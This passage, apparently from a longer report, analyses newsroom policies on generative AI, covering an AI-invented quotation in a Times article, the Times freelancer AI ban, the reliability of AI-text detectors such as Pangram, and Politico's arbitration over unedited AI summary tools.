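The principles also require any use of generative AI to "begin with factual information vetted by our journalists". This makes sense for a tool that summarizes a finished article but fits badly with search, which reporters use to find facts they don't yet have. Taken literally, the requirement would forbid the AI research that the company's training materials encouraged.

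### How a summary turns into a quotation

The Times told Cyca that the reporter had used AI to find Poilievre's most recent public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech and what looked like quotations transcribed from it. The spokesperson would not name the tool, so exactly what went wrong is unknown. If the tool worked like other AI search products, it passed text from its search results to a language model. For a video, that text could be full captions, or only a title and a short description.

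The summary probably became a quotation when the model wrote its answer. Journalists use quotation marks to show that the words inside are exact. A language model generates them the same way as the rest of its answer, and they are likely to appear when someone asks what a politician said. Unless the software copies quotations directly from the source or checks them against it afterwards, as some does, the model can put quotation marks around its own paraphrase, and the result looks the same as a real quotation.

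The link made the mistake harder to notice because it led to a real speech by the right person. This made the answer look sourced, although the link showed only that the speech existed.

Stevis-Gridneff could have caught the error by listening for the sentence in the video before she put it in her draft. If the video had captions, she could have searched them for "turncoats". Either check would have taken minutes, and the page with the video would probably have shown that the speech was in April. An editor could have caught the error by asking for the link to the video and the time of the quotation. Removing the quotation marks would still have left Poilievre credited with the wrong proposal.

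Cyca considers this much worse than an ordinary mistake. Cyca writes that journalism used to treat fabrication as unforgivable, and that the Times reporter Jayson Blair left in disgrace in 2003 after regularly inventing details. By contrast, the paper seemed to play down the Poilievre quotation. Cyca argues that firing freelancers is an easy way to look strict while a bureau chief's habits set the real policy.

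Blair knew he was making things up, and there is no sign that Stevis-Gridneff did, so the comparison with him goes too far. A closer parallel is Ars Technica, which retracted a whole article over invented quotations in February 2026. Its *Editor's Note* (2026) called this "a serious failure of our standards", and Dupré reported that the writer was later fired. The Times replaced one passage and announced no discipline. It may have acted in private, as employers often do, and Stevis-Gridneff told Cyca that she was not at liberty to discuss the matter. On the public record, though, the freelance case and the staff case at the Times ended very differently.

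### What the policy tells freelancers

On 12 May, 11 days after the correction, the Times emailed all its freelancers about generative AI. A spokesperson told CJR that the email had nothing to do with recent events (*Erroneous AI*, 2026). CJR found the timing strange because a bureau chief, not a freelancer, had written the Carney article.

The email summarizes a longer document, the Newsroom and Opinion Policy on Freelancers' Use of Generative A.I. Tools. Its general rule is that everything freelancers submit must be "the product of human creativity and craft" and consist solely of their own work. The email that Pugliese reproduced and the parts of the policy that Dupré quoted also contain more specific rules on four subjects.

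First, freelancers may not use these tools to "create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their work. Preston's request to "expand and smooth" a draft would clearly break this rule, as would a request for minor edits such as correcting commas.

The policy also bars freelancers from submitting anything they have entered into an AI tool, even if they use none of the output. A critic who asks a chatbot to check a finished review for mistakes, ignores the answer and submits the review unchanged would break this rule. The email also tells freelancers not to enter anyone's copyrighted text or any material intended for their Times work, which would include notes and interview transcripts.

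The email states two exceptions. Freelancers may use AI for "high-level brainstorming" if they don't enter such material, and, with prior written approval, they may use AI tools when reporting on them. The brainstorming exception is hard to separate from the ban on using AI to "guide" writing. Asking for five possible angles on housing costs is presumably brainstorming, but asking which angle should come first sounds more like guidance. The email describes the permitted uses as limited ones "including" brainstorming, which leaves open whether there are others.

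Finally, the policy names the chatbots Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity, the image generators Adobe Firefly, DALL-E and Midjourney, and "AI-powered search products like Google AI Overviews". Freelancers who search Google will sometimes see an AI Overview without asking for one, because Google often puts them above its ordinary results. The rule would be easier to follow if it specified whether reading one counts as use.

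### A reminder or a new rule

The Times called the email a "periodic reminder" and wrote as if the policy already existed. Dupré also described it as a reminder in May. In December, however, Dupré wrote in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (2026) that the paper had "issued strict new guidance" that month. The later article refers back to the May article and offers no new evidence for the change.

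The email was therefore a restatement, at least in form, but the policy behind it could still have been quite recent. The word "formalized" suggests that the Times had turned a looser rule into a written one, and its statement to the press mentioned "updated guidance". When Futurism asked about an outside contributor's essay in March, the paper pointed to its looser general rules, though a strict ban would have been more natural to cite. This is only weak evidence that the Times adopted the ban between March and May, because a press office may prefer to cite public documents. An earlier copy of the policy would show whether the ban was already in place.

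### Three uses under both sets of rules

The Times's staff guidance on AI encouraged several things that its separate freelancer policy forbids. Pugliese concluded that the paper was holding freelancers to the same restrictions as its staff, which is wrong about AI.

| Use | Freelancer | Staff reporter |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot corrects the grammar of a draft | Forbidden | Allowed with an approved tool |
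| An AI search gives background for a story | Probably forbidden | Allowed with an approved tool, if the reporter checks the results |
| A chatbot summarizes an interview transcript | Forbidden | Probably allowed with an approved tool, unless the material is confidential |

The policy clearly covers a grammar check if the freelancer uses a chatbot, but less clearly if a word processor suggests the correction. The policy covers generative AI, and many spelling checkers are older software, but some writing programs now combine the two. Jonathan Alpert, an opinion contributor who denied using AI to write a November 2026 essay, said that he knew of the Times's strict policies and had occasionally accepted automatic spelling and grammar suggestions. He evidently saw no conflict, and he may have been right. The Stanford Daily, a student newspaper, avoids the question by naming a popular grammar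 program. Its *Newsroom Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* bans AI in copy editing, "including the use of tools like Grammarly".

Staff may ask an approved tool to suggest edits. Their guidance forbids "significant" revision, but fixing grammar is well short of that and presumably too minor to need a label.

Whether freelancers can use AI for background searches depends largely on why their policy names search products. If the Times meant to ban those products, a freelancer can't use Perplexity to find out when a bridge opened. If the products are only listed as examples of generative tools, a search might be acceptable because it involves no drafting or unpublished material. The strict reading seems more likely because the permitted uses are supposed to be limited. The Stanford Daily is again more explicit and lets its writers use AI as a search engine.

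A staff reporter may do the same search, which is essentially what Stevis-Gridneff did. The Times has not disclosed whether it had approved the tool she used, so it is unclear whether she broke a rule by choosing it. The stricter rule for freelancers would probably have prevented her mistake, but it doesn't cover staff reporters. A simpler rule against publishing any quotation from an AI tool without finding the words in the original would also have prevented it.

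Freelancers aren't allowed to use AI to summarize a transcript because the ban covers the material they put into the tool. It applies even if they only use the summary to find a passage in a two-hour interview and don't quote from it. Ordinary transcription software may be acceptable, since speech recognition isn't necessarily generative AI, but a service that automatically adds a summary is probably forbidden.

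Staff guidance encouraged using AI to summarize research papers, eWeek reported, so reporters should be allowed to put an on-the-record interview, but not confidential material, into an approved tool. They would still have to take every quotation from the recording. Otherwise, an interview summary could lead to the same error as the summary of Poilievre's speech.

The company has decent reasons to treat staff and freelancers differently. It can train its staff and give them business accounts with agreed privacy terms, while a freelancer might paste a confidential document into a free app. But a reader who objects to AI edits presumably objects to them from either group.

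### Whether the ban answers the Guild

The policy on whether freelancers may use AI in their prose is about as clear as it can be, although the Guild complained that the rules were unclear. Freelancers and the Guild members who edit their work no longer have to decide what "substantial use" means.

The policy changes nothing for staff. Cyca asked the Times whether its articles may include AI-generated text if someone checks it for errors, and the spokesperson declined to answer. A paper with clear staff rules should be able to answer that in one sentence. Management wrote its detailed restrictions for people outside the union, who had no part in negotiating them and have no grievance procedure if an editor accuses them of a violation.

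Clear wording also becomes less useful when people can't tell whether they are using AI. In November 2026, the Times told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027, the newest version of Adobe's editing program, on assignments. According to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), the Times warned that the program has features that use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and could leave a label in the file identifying the photograph as AI-generated. The May policy already banned AI-modified images, but a photographer can't obey that ban without knowing which tools use AI. Naming a version of the software solved most of the problem, but maybe not all of it, because generative tools in the 2026 version may write the same labels.

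This episode supports part of management's argument for flexibility, because the Times reacted the same month Adobe released the program. But a contract could ban AI-generated material in published photographs and let management decide which programs are safe.

The labels also let the Times check photographs in a way it can't check text. Adobe's software adds them automatically when someone uses certain generative tools, and users can't turn them off. A paragraph that a freelancer copies from a chatbot into an email normally carries no such record.

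The May email doesn't say how the Times will find out about forbidden AI use. It doesn't require freelancers to declare, when they file, that they used no AI, or to keep drafts that could show how they worked. Readers were able to expose both the Preston review and the Poilievre quotation only because each contained something they could compare with a public source.

The email also doesn't set a penalty or say whether the AI policy is part of the ethical journalism policy that binds freelancers by contract. In practice, the Times can stop commissioning someone whatever the contract says. Using AI to correct a comma and using it to write a review both violate the rule, so the punishment depends entirely on the editors' judgment. A freelancer who once used a chatbot to check spelling would have good reason to keep quiet about it, even if the editors would have forgiven the mistake.

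## Essays suspected of AI writing and what detectors can show

Readers could compare the Preston review and the false Poilievre quotation with public sources, but a personal essay or opinion piece often contains nothing they can check this way. If they suspect that a chatbot wrote it, they have only its style, the author's account and the result from an AI detector such as Pangram. Two Times contributors faced such suspicions in 2026. Kate Gilgan admitted using chatbots but denied that they had written her essay, and Jonathan Alpert denied using AI to write at all.

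### Kate Gilgan's "Modern Love" essay

"Modern Love" is the Times's column of personal essays about relationships. In the fall of 2025 it ran Gilgan's account of losing custody of her son because of her alcoholism. The following March, Becky Tuch of Lit Mag News posted an excerpt on X and wrote that it "reads EXACTLY like AI slop". One line began "Not hate. Not anger. Just the flat finality of a heart".

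Chatbots often reject one or two ideas before naming another, and they often use groups of three. Human essayists do this too, and the models learned to write from human prose. Dupré reported that Ann Bauer, a writer whom the column's longtime editor had edited, said the passage sounded like his editing, although she thought it could be AI.

The detectors also gave conflicting results. Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, ran the essay through Pangram, which attributed more than 60% of the text to AI. The Atlantic then tried four other detectors. Two attributed 30% to AI, one detected none, and one flagged possible AI use but gave no percentage. These results come from Dear Hueman's *AI Is Infiltrating The New York Times and Prestigious Media* (2026), an openly AI-written summary of The Atlantic's report.

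Gilgan's own statements are better evidence. She told The Atlantic that she had not copied and pasted from a chatbot but had used several for "inspiration and guidance and correction", according to Landymore in *Study*, another Futurism article. She told Dupré, in *We Talked to a Writer Accused of Publishing An AI-Generated Essay*, that the essay grew out of a novel she had drafted about the same events. She said she asked AI to collect everything it could find online that might help her get into the Times, then ran her drafts through chatbots and asked whether they sounded histrionic or blamed her ex-husband too much. After getting advice from one to focus on a tight story arc, she rewrote the essay.

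So far, Gilgan has described getting advice, and all the sentences could still be hers. But she also compared the chatbots to an editor who rephrases a sentence or two and changes some words without adding new sentences, and said "it was the same with this". She probably meant that some of the wording came from a chatbot, even if she typed it herself.

She admitted using AI, but neither her admission nor the scores show how much of the text AI wrote. The amount matters because the Times's handbook calls for disclosure only if the use was "substantial", and the column carried no disclosure. The freelancer policy that the Times circulated in May 2026 would make the amount irrelevant, since it bans using AI even to guide or clean up a piece. In response to the controversy, the Times said that its journalism "is inherently a human endeavor", which did not address whether this essay had complied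 with its rules.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

Pangram is a classifier, a model that learns from labeled examples how to sort texts. *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026) summarizes how the company makes those examples. It starts with texts known to be written by humans and has a language model write a new text on the same topic as each one. It also has a model edit parts of the originals. Because the human and AI versions share a topic, the detector has to learn differences in how they are written.

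The company also uses "hard-negative mining", according to the research group Epoch AI, which generally means finding human texts that the detector wrongly flags and retraining it on them. GPTZero, a competing product, relies on how predictable a text's words are and how much that predictability varies within the text. The two detectors can disagree about the same essay because they check for different things.

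Pangram divides a text into segments, scores each one and combines the scores. A result of 70% means that the software attributes about 70% of the text to AI, not that there is a 70% chance the author used AI or that AI supplied 70% of the ideas.

The percentage is unreliable even as a measure of the text when a person and a model have both worked on it. A detector may correctly find that AI was involved but be badly wrong about how much. Ronacher writes that Pangram will often call posts 100% AI when people use a model as a writing assistant, even though the writers don't see their posts that way. The result can also depend on the surrounding text. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer describes putting AI-generated passages inside human writing and getting a verdict of 100% human, then doing the reverse and getting 100% AI.

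### What a false-positive rate means

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly calls AI-written. People easily confuse this with the chance that a flagged text was written by a human, which also depends on how many of the tested texts are AI-written.

*AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Semafor ran a month of guest columns from the Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal through the AI detector Pangram. Of 310 columns, Pangram rated 10 as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI. A Pangram spokesperson said the detector's false-positive rate was 0.01%.

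If people wrote all 310 columns without AI, Pangram should wrongly flag 310 × 0.0001 = 0.031 of them at its claimed false-positive rate of 0.01%, or about one column every 32 months. Ten flags would be almost impossible to explain as errors at that rate. If the true rate were 1%, a hundred times higher, we would expect 3.1 false flags.

| False-positive rate | Expected false flags in 310 human columns | Chance of at least one |
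|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, as the maker claims | 0.03 | 3% |
| 0.1%, ten times higher | 0.3 | 27% |
| 1%, a hundred times higher | 3.1 | 96% |

Even at a 1% error rate, errors alone would produce ten or more flags less than once in 500 such months, so Semafor could still conclude that AI writing had reached these pages. But an editor who dropped all ten contributors would probably be unfair to about three of them, and couldn't tell from the scores which three.

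Pangram's actual false positive rate is uncertain. Its *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives about one in 10,000 overall, with some variation, and according to Ronacher, the company claimed 0.0041% in a 2026 paper. Epoch AI tested 495 passages that 99 authors had written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while a third detector, Originality.ai, flagged 19. That is a good result for Pangram, but zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.6%, so the test was too small to confirm the company's figures. In the larger newspaper audit by Russell and colleagues, the rate was 0.1% for opinion pieces published before ChatGPT's release.

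These tests use old writing because it is the easiest to confirm as human. They can't detect errors that arise because people have begun to write like the chatbot prose they read every day. They may also be a poor measure of errors on work by people writing in a second language, which detectors sometimes flag, according to Stanford research that Albergotti mentions.

Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College and a native of Venezuela, raised this concern after Pangram rated his Washington Post column 100% AI. But he also said he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. If his account is complete, the rating correctly indicated some AI use but greatly overstated how much.

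Detectors also miss AI text. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught all 297 passages that models had written from a simple prompt. When the models imitated an author's style after seeing five sample passages, Pangram missed 30 of 297, including a quarter of the scientific ones. *America Has a Pangram Problem*, an article in The Atlantic, describes another test in which Pangram missed about one AI text in 70. A "human" verdict therefore deserves less confidence than an "AI" verdict, and a contributor who takes some trouble to hide AI use has a fair chance of succeeding.

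### The audit of American newspapers

Russell and colleagues used Pangram to estimate how common AI text was across newspapers. Detectors are better suited to this than to judging individual writers. The researchers examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025, and 44,803 opinion pieces that the Times, the Post and the Journal ran between August 2022 and September 2025.

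Pangram rated 9.1% of the 186,507 articles, about 17,000, as partly or wholly AI-generated. Even a false-positive rate of 1%, much higher than the company's figure, would account for at most about 1,900 of them, so the conclusion that AI text was common would still hold. The share of articles flagged was 9.3% at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones.

At the three national papers, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as other articles to contain AI text in the summer of 2025 (4.56% against 0.71%). The ratio was about 10 at the Post and nearly 7 at the Journal, but only 1.6 at the Times. The Times ratio is less certain because the paper supplied few of the roughly 10,000 news articles. Its share was at most about an eighth, since the combined news rate is so close to the Post's and the Journal's. The Times's news rate of 1.80% is therefore based on perhaps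 two dozen flagged articles.

Most of the AI text in the opinion pages came from guests. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while Pangram flagged fewer than 0.5% of pieces by veteran columnists. Guests write without a newsroom's training and supervision, which may explain part of the difference.

Pangram flagged only 0.71% of the three papers' news articles, so even if every flag was a mistake, its false-positive rate on them was at most about 0.7%. The 1% false-positive rate in the Semafor example is therefore probably too high for professional news writing in 2025. It could still be right for some guest contributors, who write in more varied styles.

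Very few of the flagged articles that the audit's researchers checked by hand disclosed AI use. The first version, in October 2025, reported five of 100 (5%), and the latest reports seven of 200 (3.5%). The abstract still gives the older count, even in the paper by Russell and colleagues that appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

*AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, the University of Maryland's announcement of the first version, contains two other figures that differ from the paper's. It gives the newspaper chain Boone a rate of 20.9%, which the latest version lowers to 18.3%. It also reports 219 opinion articles with AI content, but in the paper 219 is the number of authors, and the paper's percentages imply about 430 articles.

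The researchers also checked facts in 100 articles that Pangram rated AI-generated and 100 that it rated human. They found at least one false claim in 41 of the AI-rated articles and five of the human-rated ones. One article claimed that 52% of adult American women were on Medicaid, when the figure was 19%. The researchers could not find some quotations in the record of the meeting they supposedly came from.

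AI may not have caused all the extra errors, because small papers use more AI and probably also have fewer editors to catch mistakes. The figure is also a poor guide to the Times, because this check covered articles that Pangram rated AI-generated, while most flagged articles at the three national papers mixed human and AI text.

Pangram's involvement is a further reason for caution. Its founders, Max Spero and Bradley Emi, are among the authors, and two other authors worked with the company, according to the university's announcement. Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits from evidence that undisclosed AI text is common in newspapers and that its product can find it.

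The researchers compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles, and the two detectors gave the same result for 88.2%. But of the 500 articles that Pangram classified as AI-generated, GPTZero classified 108 as human. The researchers say this is probably because the two products treat mixed text differently. That may be right, but a disagreement over more than a fifth of the flagged articles is too large to ignore when a person's reputation depends on a single result. The researchers also warn against treating their results as proof of who wrote an article or as accusations against individual journalists.

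### Jonathan Alpert's opinion essay

On 25 November 2026 the Times published an essay in which Alpert, a psychotherapist, argued against cutting off relatives over their politics. Readers posted Pangram results that attributed more than 70% of it to AI. Dupré also ran the essay through Pangram and got the same result, but this adds little evidence because the software and the text were the same.

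Dupré's tests of Alpert's other work are more informative. Pangram attributed more than 90% of the text in several of his 2026 articles to AI, and rated a handful 100% AI. It rated a 2012 essay he wrote for the Times 100% human, which counts against the idea that he has always written in a style that triggers false positives.

Several high scores are harder to dismiss than one, but they aren't independent. If something in Alpert's current style causes Pangram to misclassify it as AI writing, the same error will probably occur in every article. Multiplying the company's false positive rate of one in 10,000 by itself for each new article would therefore overstate the evidence that Alpert used AI.

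Alpert said he had not used AI to write the Times essay or any of the others. His explanations were that his writing had changed a great deal over the years and that Times editors had revised the essay several times. He also suspected that some of the criticism was politically motivated, which may be true but does not affect the scores.

His style may have changed, but it would have had to move toward whatever Pangram associates with AI. Editing at the Times is a weaker explanation. An editor there who used an approved AI tool to tighten paragraphs could have raised this essay's score, but his articles for other outlets also scored highly.

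When Dupré asked whether AI had generated or edited any of the final text, Alpert answered, "I wrote the article myself." The automatic suggestions he sometimes accepted could help explain such a high score if his software offered to rewrite whole sentences, but ordinary spelling corrections seem unlikely to produce one.

The pattern gives the Times good reason to ask Alpert how he wrote the essay, but it doesn't prove that he used AI, let alone that he lied. His drafts would be much better evidence, especially if his word processor saved earlier versions. The Times presumably also has the text he first submitted and its editors' changes, so it could check whether the passages Pangram flagged were in the original. The Times didn't respond to Dupré's request for comment.

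Alpert asked whether writers must now spend extra time documenting their work in case someone accuses them. Keeping drafts takes little effort, but it is unfair to expect contributors to do so without telling them in advance. Because the Times's ban is so broad, a clear instruction to keep drafts would help honest contributors.

### The Times's ban and the Journal's acceptance

The Wall Street Journal's opinion section would probably have accepted AI help with Alpert's essay. On 24 August 2026 it ran a column by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticizing Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's interventions in the bond market. After Pangram rated the text 100% AI, a reporter asked Druckenmiller about it for NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller's WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. He answered, "Of course I used AI," and compared it to using a calculator for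 math. He denied that AI had written the whole column and said he had rejected many of its suggestions.

The Journal said that Stanley Druckenmiller had not broken its policies (Nover (2026), in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*). Paul Gigot, who edits the opinion pages, said the question was whether a contributor's piece "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author had the standing to make it. His defense covered only those pages, and the newsroom has a separate AI policy (Axios (2026), in *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex*). Some newsroom staff and the paper's union worried about the precedent (LoGiurato (2026), in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon*).

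Gigot explained his reasons in a column quoted at length in *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026). His staff may not use AI to draft anything, because readers need to know that the staff's ideas and prose are original. He argued that outside contributors are not professional writers but have expertise that readers value. Many politicians and chief executives already employ speechwriters, and he asked how different that was from using AI to streamline an essay.

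The Times is stricter with outside contributors than with its staff, whereas the Journal's opinion section is stricter with its staff. The Times bars AI in "developing and drafting guest essays", according to Albergotti. Spiers, a regular contributor, writes in *On The Wall Street Journal's A.I.-Written Op-ed* that her contract with Times Opinion forbids using AI for any aspect of writing her columns. The Times's reasons are that contributors' work must be their own and that readers don't distinguish between freelancers and staff.

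Gigot's comparison with speechwriters is a fair challenge to anyone who accepts ghostwritten columns but objects to AI. Kennedy (2026), in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, concedes that many op-eds, like major political speeches, are not the named author's own work. As written, the Times's requirement that freelancers submit only their own work would also exclude ghostwriting, but it is unclear whether the paper enforces this against a senator with a communications staff.

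But a human ghostwriter normally interviews the author and can explain where a fact came from. A model may invent a fact or, as in Preston's case, insert another writer's sentence, and an author who didn't write the text is less likely to notice either problem.

The Journal's test works best for someone like Druckenmiller, whose readers mainly want an experienced investor's view of the bond market, and badly for "Modern Love", where readers want the writer's own account of an experience. Livingstone argued in *AI in The New York Times "Modern Love" Column* that Gilgan's subject required a great deal of introspection and that she seemed to have handed some of it to chatbots. On that view, her AI use was more serious than Druckenmiller's, even if chatbots supplied far fewer of her words.

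A ban is also hard to enforce. In Semafor's count, Pangram flagged 12 guest columns in the Times, 17 in the Post and 21 in the Journal as partly or mostly AI. Judging which policy works best would require knowing how many guest columns each paper ran. The Post requires guests to confirm that they did not use AI to create or manipulate their submissions, so if Pangram is even roughly right, AI text still gets published despite bans and signed promises.

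That August, after readers questioned a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann, the Financial Times, which also bans AI in writing, added a note saying that AI had condensed a longer draft, contrary to its code. Gigot doubts that routine disclosure would work, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima, because editors might have to question every contributor about exactly how they had used a chatbot. Having contributors state on a short form whether AI had supplied any of the wording would take much less work. A Journal contributor could honestly answer yes without losing the commission, but a New York Times contributor who did so would be admitting to breaking the rules.

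## AI summaries without an editor at Politico and the Times

Times editors handled the Preston review and the Poilievre article before publication, even if they didn't know that a model had written some of the words. Showing readers AI text that no editor has read is a different problem. Politico did this in 2024 and 2025, and its union took the company to arbitration and won. The Times began doing it in the summer of 2026, on a search page that it showed to a small share of visitors. Politico had a contract that required human oversight of AI, while the Times had only its own policy.

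### Politico's AI clauses

The PEN Guild represents roughly 250 journalists at Politico and its sister site E&E News. It reached its first contract in 2024, after 20 months of negotiations. The three-year agreement contained some of the industry's first contract language on AI, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*.

Two of its provisions mattered in the dispute. One requires Politico to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces an AI tool that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. The other applies when Politico or its employees use AI to "supplement or assist in their newsgathering", including collecting and organizing information. Such use must comply with Politico's "standards of journalistic ethics and involve human oversight". The wording comes from Techdirt's *Politico Management Insists “AI” Shouldn’t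 Be Held To Any Sort Of Human*, a blog post openly hostile to the company.

Both provisions were ambiguous. A product for subscribers might not change any reporter's duties, in which case Politico would owe no notice. "Newsgathering" usually means the work reporters do before they write, so the company could argue that a tool that repackages finished articles does no newsgathering. The quoted passage also doesn't specify what a person must do to oversee the AI.

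The digital publisher Ziff Davis agreed to tighter wording with its union in July 2024. Nieman Lab reported that any content created by generative AI there must have "the editorial review of human beings with editing responsibilities". This rule would cover a report for subscribers whether or not anyone called it newsgathering, and a check by an engineer wouldn't satisfy it.

### What the tools published

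Politico's AI feature, Live Summaries, covered the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and the vice-presidential debate that fall. The summaries appeared near the top of the homepage, outside the normal publishing system, and nobody edited them, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, and the union said the feature also attributed political actions to the wrong people.

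In NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025), the union complained that Politico had quietly removed these errors. The union later said the arbitrator found that the company had left errors uncorrected. Both statements would be true if Politico deleted some of the text without publishing a correction.

The other product, the Capitol AI Report-Builder, launched in March 2025 for subscribers to Politico Pro, an expensive service for people who follow policy closely. The tool wrote a report of about 500 words on a topic the subscriber entered, with a headline and citations to articles by Politico's reporters, and no editor reviewed it.

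Staff tested the tool with organizations they had made up. Tani (2025) reported in *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* that the tool described the "Basket Weavers Guild" as lobbying Congress on data privacy and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers" as supporting a real bill on taxing tips. No paying subscriber would ask about these groups, but one might well ask about a real trade association that Politico had never covered. The tool could presumably have invented that group's lobbying in the same way, and the answer would not have looked absurd.

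The tool also made errors when no one was trying to trick it. One report referred to the "potential overturning" of *Roe v. Wade* and said that Indiana Republicans were considering a special session on abortion. The Supreme Court had overturned *Roe* in June 2022, after Politico broke the news that it was about to. The tool had most likely drawn on an article from the weeks before the decision, which was accurate when an editor approved it. A summary can therefore be false even if every article behind it was correct when published and the model paraphrased them faithfully.

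### Politico's defense

Politico said its subscribers had requested a customizable summary more than any other feature and were thrilled with the early results. It told users that the tool was still in beta testing, and its product team fixed some of the errors staff had flagged, including the one about *Roe*. Management compared the tool to a search engine for Politico's reporting and denied that it replaced journalists.

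The comparison with a search engine is only partly right. A search for *Roe* might also have turned up an article from May 2022, but the reader would have seen the original headline and probably the date. The Report-Builder instead generated a new text under a new headline, with Politico's branding.

At the arbitration hearing on 11 July 2025, deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz argued that the newsroom's standards didn't apply to the tool. He said it was "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial workers didn't review its output. Asked whether he would publish some of its faulty output as articles, he said no, because the way it presented the information "does not reflect reality". According to MediaPost, he also said, "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article." Nieman Lab obtained the transcript, and *Politico editors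 say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) quoted the outlet's report.

Politico's argument is close to circular. The union complained that no editor oversaw the tool, and Politico argued that the tool was exempt partly because no editor oversaw it. On that reasoning, a company could avoid any oversight clause by keeping its editors away from the product.

A better version of the defense is that publishers have long sold things the newsroom doesn't edit, such as databases and advertisements, which a journalists' contract doesn't obviously cover. But people paid for the Report-Builder because it drew on Politico's journalism, and it cited particular reporters' work. A lobbyist who acted on a false report might reasonably have blamed those reporters. Ariel Wittenberg, who chairs the PEN Guild, said in the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall* that text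 doesn't meet Politico's ethical standards if it is inaccurate, departs from the stylebook and goes uncorrected.

### The arbitrator's decision

The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. By the union's account, he found that Politico had launched both products without the notice, bargaining and human oversight that the contract required.

Aspen Digital, the technology program of the Aspen Institute, mentions only the lack of notice in a newsletter item that it later corrected to reflect the decision better. The union's version is probably more complete. Its parent union, CWA, also reported that two provisions were broken, and the remarks the union has quoted from the decision are about accuracy, which would hardly have mattered if notice had been the only issue.

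In those remarks, the arbitrator called AI the clear winner on speed. But he wrote that when judged on accuracy and accountability, AI, "as used in these instances, cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". He also called some of the reports "erroneous and even absurd", according to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*.

The words "yet" and "in these instances" allow for the possibility of a better product. But even a very accurate tool would need human oversight at Politico if the clause covered it, because the contract requires a person as well as a good result. A company can satisfy an accuracy rule, but not an oversight rule, by showing that its software is rarely wrong.

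The decision also gives some idea of what "human oversight" means when someone enforces it. Politico's engineers provided some oversight by monitoring the Report-Builder and fixing mistakes after staff complained, but that evidently wasn't enough. According to the union, the arbitrator stressed that nobody edited the text before readers saw it.

The union called the ruling an important precedent for the whole industry. Formally, it binds only Politico and the PEN Guild, because the arbitrator was interpreting their contract. The Times Guild can cite the decision in negotiations but can't enforce it.

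### What happened to the two products

Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its editor-in-chief, John Harris, told staff that they respected the decision and would honor the contract. They also wrote that Politico did "not plan on being left behind". *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) printed that message in full. They worried that new AI products and the large technology platforms were already changing how people found news and competing for Politico's readers.

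After the ruling, the union and management negotiated over the remedy for months, until the company agreed to shut down the Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* called the agreement a resounding final victory. According to Aspen Digital, Politico had decommissioned both tools by May 2026 and called this a "business decision", saying that newer technology had superseded them and that it was planning other tools.

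Both accounts may be accurate, since a company gives up an outdated product more easily than a good one. Politico can still build a successor, but it would have to follow the same notice and oversight clauses. Those clauses will probably be up for renegotiation in 2027, when the three years end.

The union filed its first grievance in August 2024 and waited about 15 months for a ruling and up to 21 for a remedy. The convention and the debate were long over by then. The Report-Builder had been available for eight months when the arbitrator ruled, and it apparently stayed available for several more.

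The clause therefore didn't keep the faulty text from readers, and the threat of a grievance didn't deter Politico from launching the tools. But the clause forced a senior editor to answer questions about the output and helped the union get rid of a product that management had defended. A union with only a company policy to rely on could have complained for just as long and achieved neither result.

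### The Times's search page

The Times's new search page answers a query with excerpts from Times articles, links and a summary written by a model. Tani reported on 23 August 2026 that the page was the news operation's first test of AI text that reached readers without going through a Times journalist or editor. The company had also begun testing an AI search feature, Wirecutter Finder, on its product-review site. Finder points users to AI-generated summaries and tips based on Wirecutter's recommendations.

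Spokesperson Graham James called the search page an experimental feature and said the company was using the latest technology "to create a better search experience". Several employees told Tani that the paper needed something like it because its search had lagged behind its other products for years. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that, in a survey across nine countries, an average of 20% of people had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the previous week.

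The Guild heard about the test at a July bargaining session, at most 53 days before Tani's article, and the test had already been running for some weeks by then. The Times had not agreed to a deadline like the 60-day one in Politico's contract, but it would have missed that deadline if the tool affected the staff's duties enough to trigger it.

In late August, only a small group of visitors could see the page, and James's statement included no date for a wider release. Jim Luttrell, the Guild's unit chair, told Tani that management was violating its own policy with the tool.

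### Whether a search summary counts as journalism

Two requirements in the public principles bear on Luttrell's charge. AI use must start from facts that Times journalists have vetted, and editors must review the result. The search page easily meets the first requirement because it draws on published articles, but on any ordinary reading it doesn't meet the second, because no editor sees the answers before readers do.

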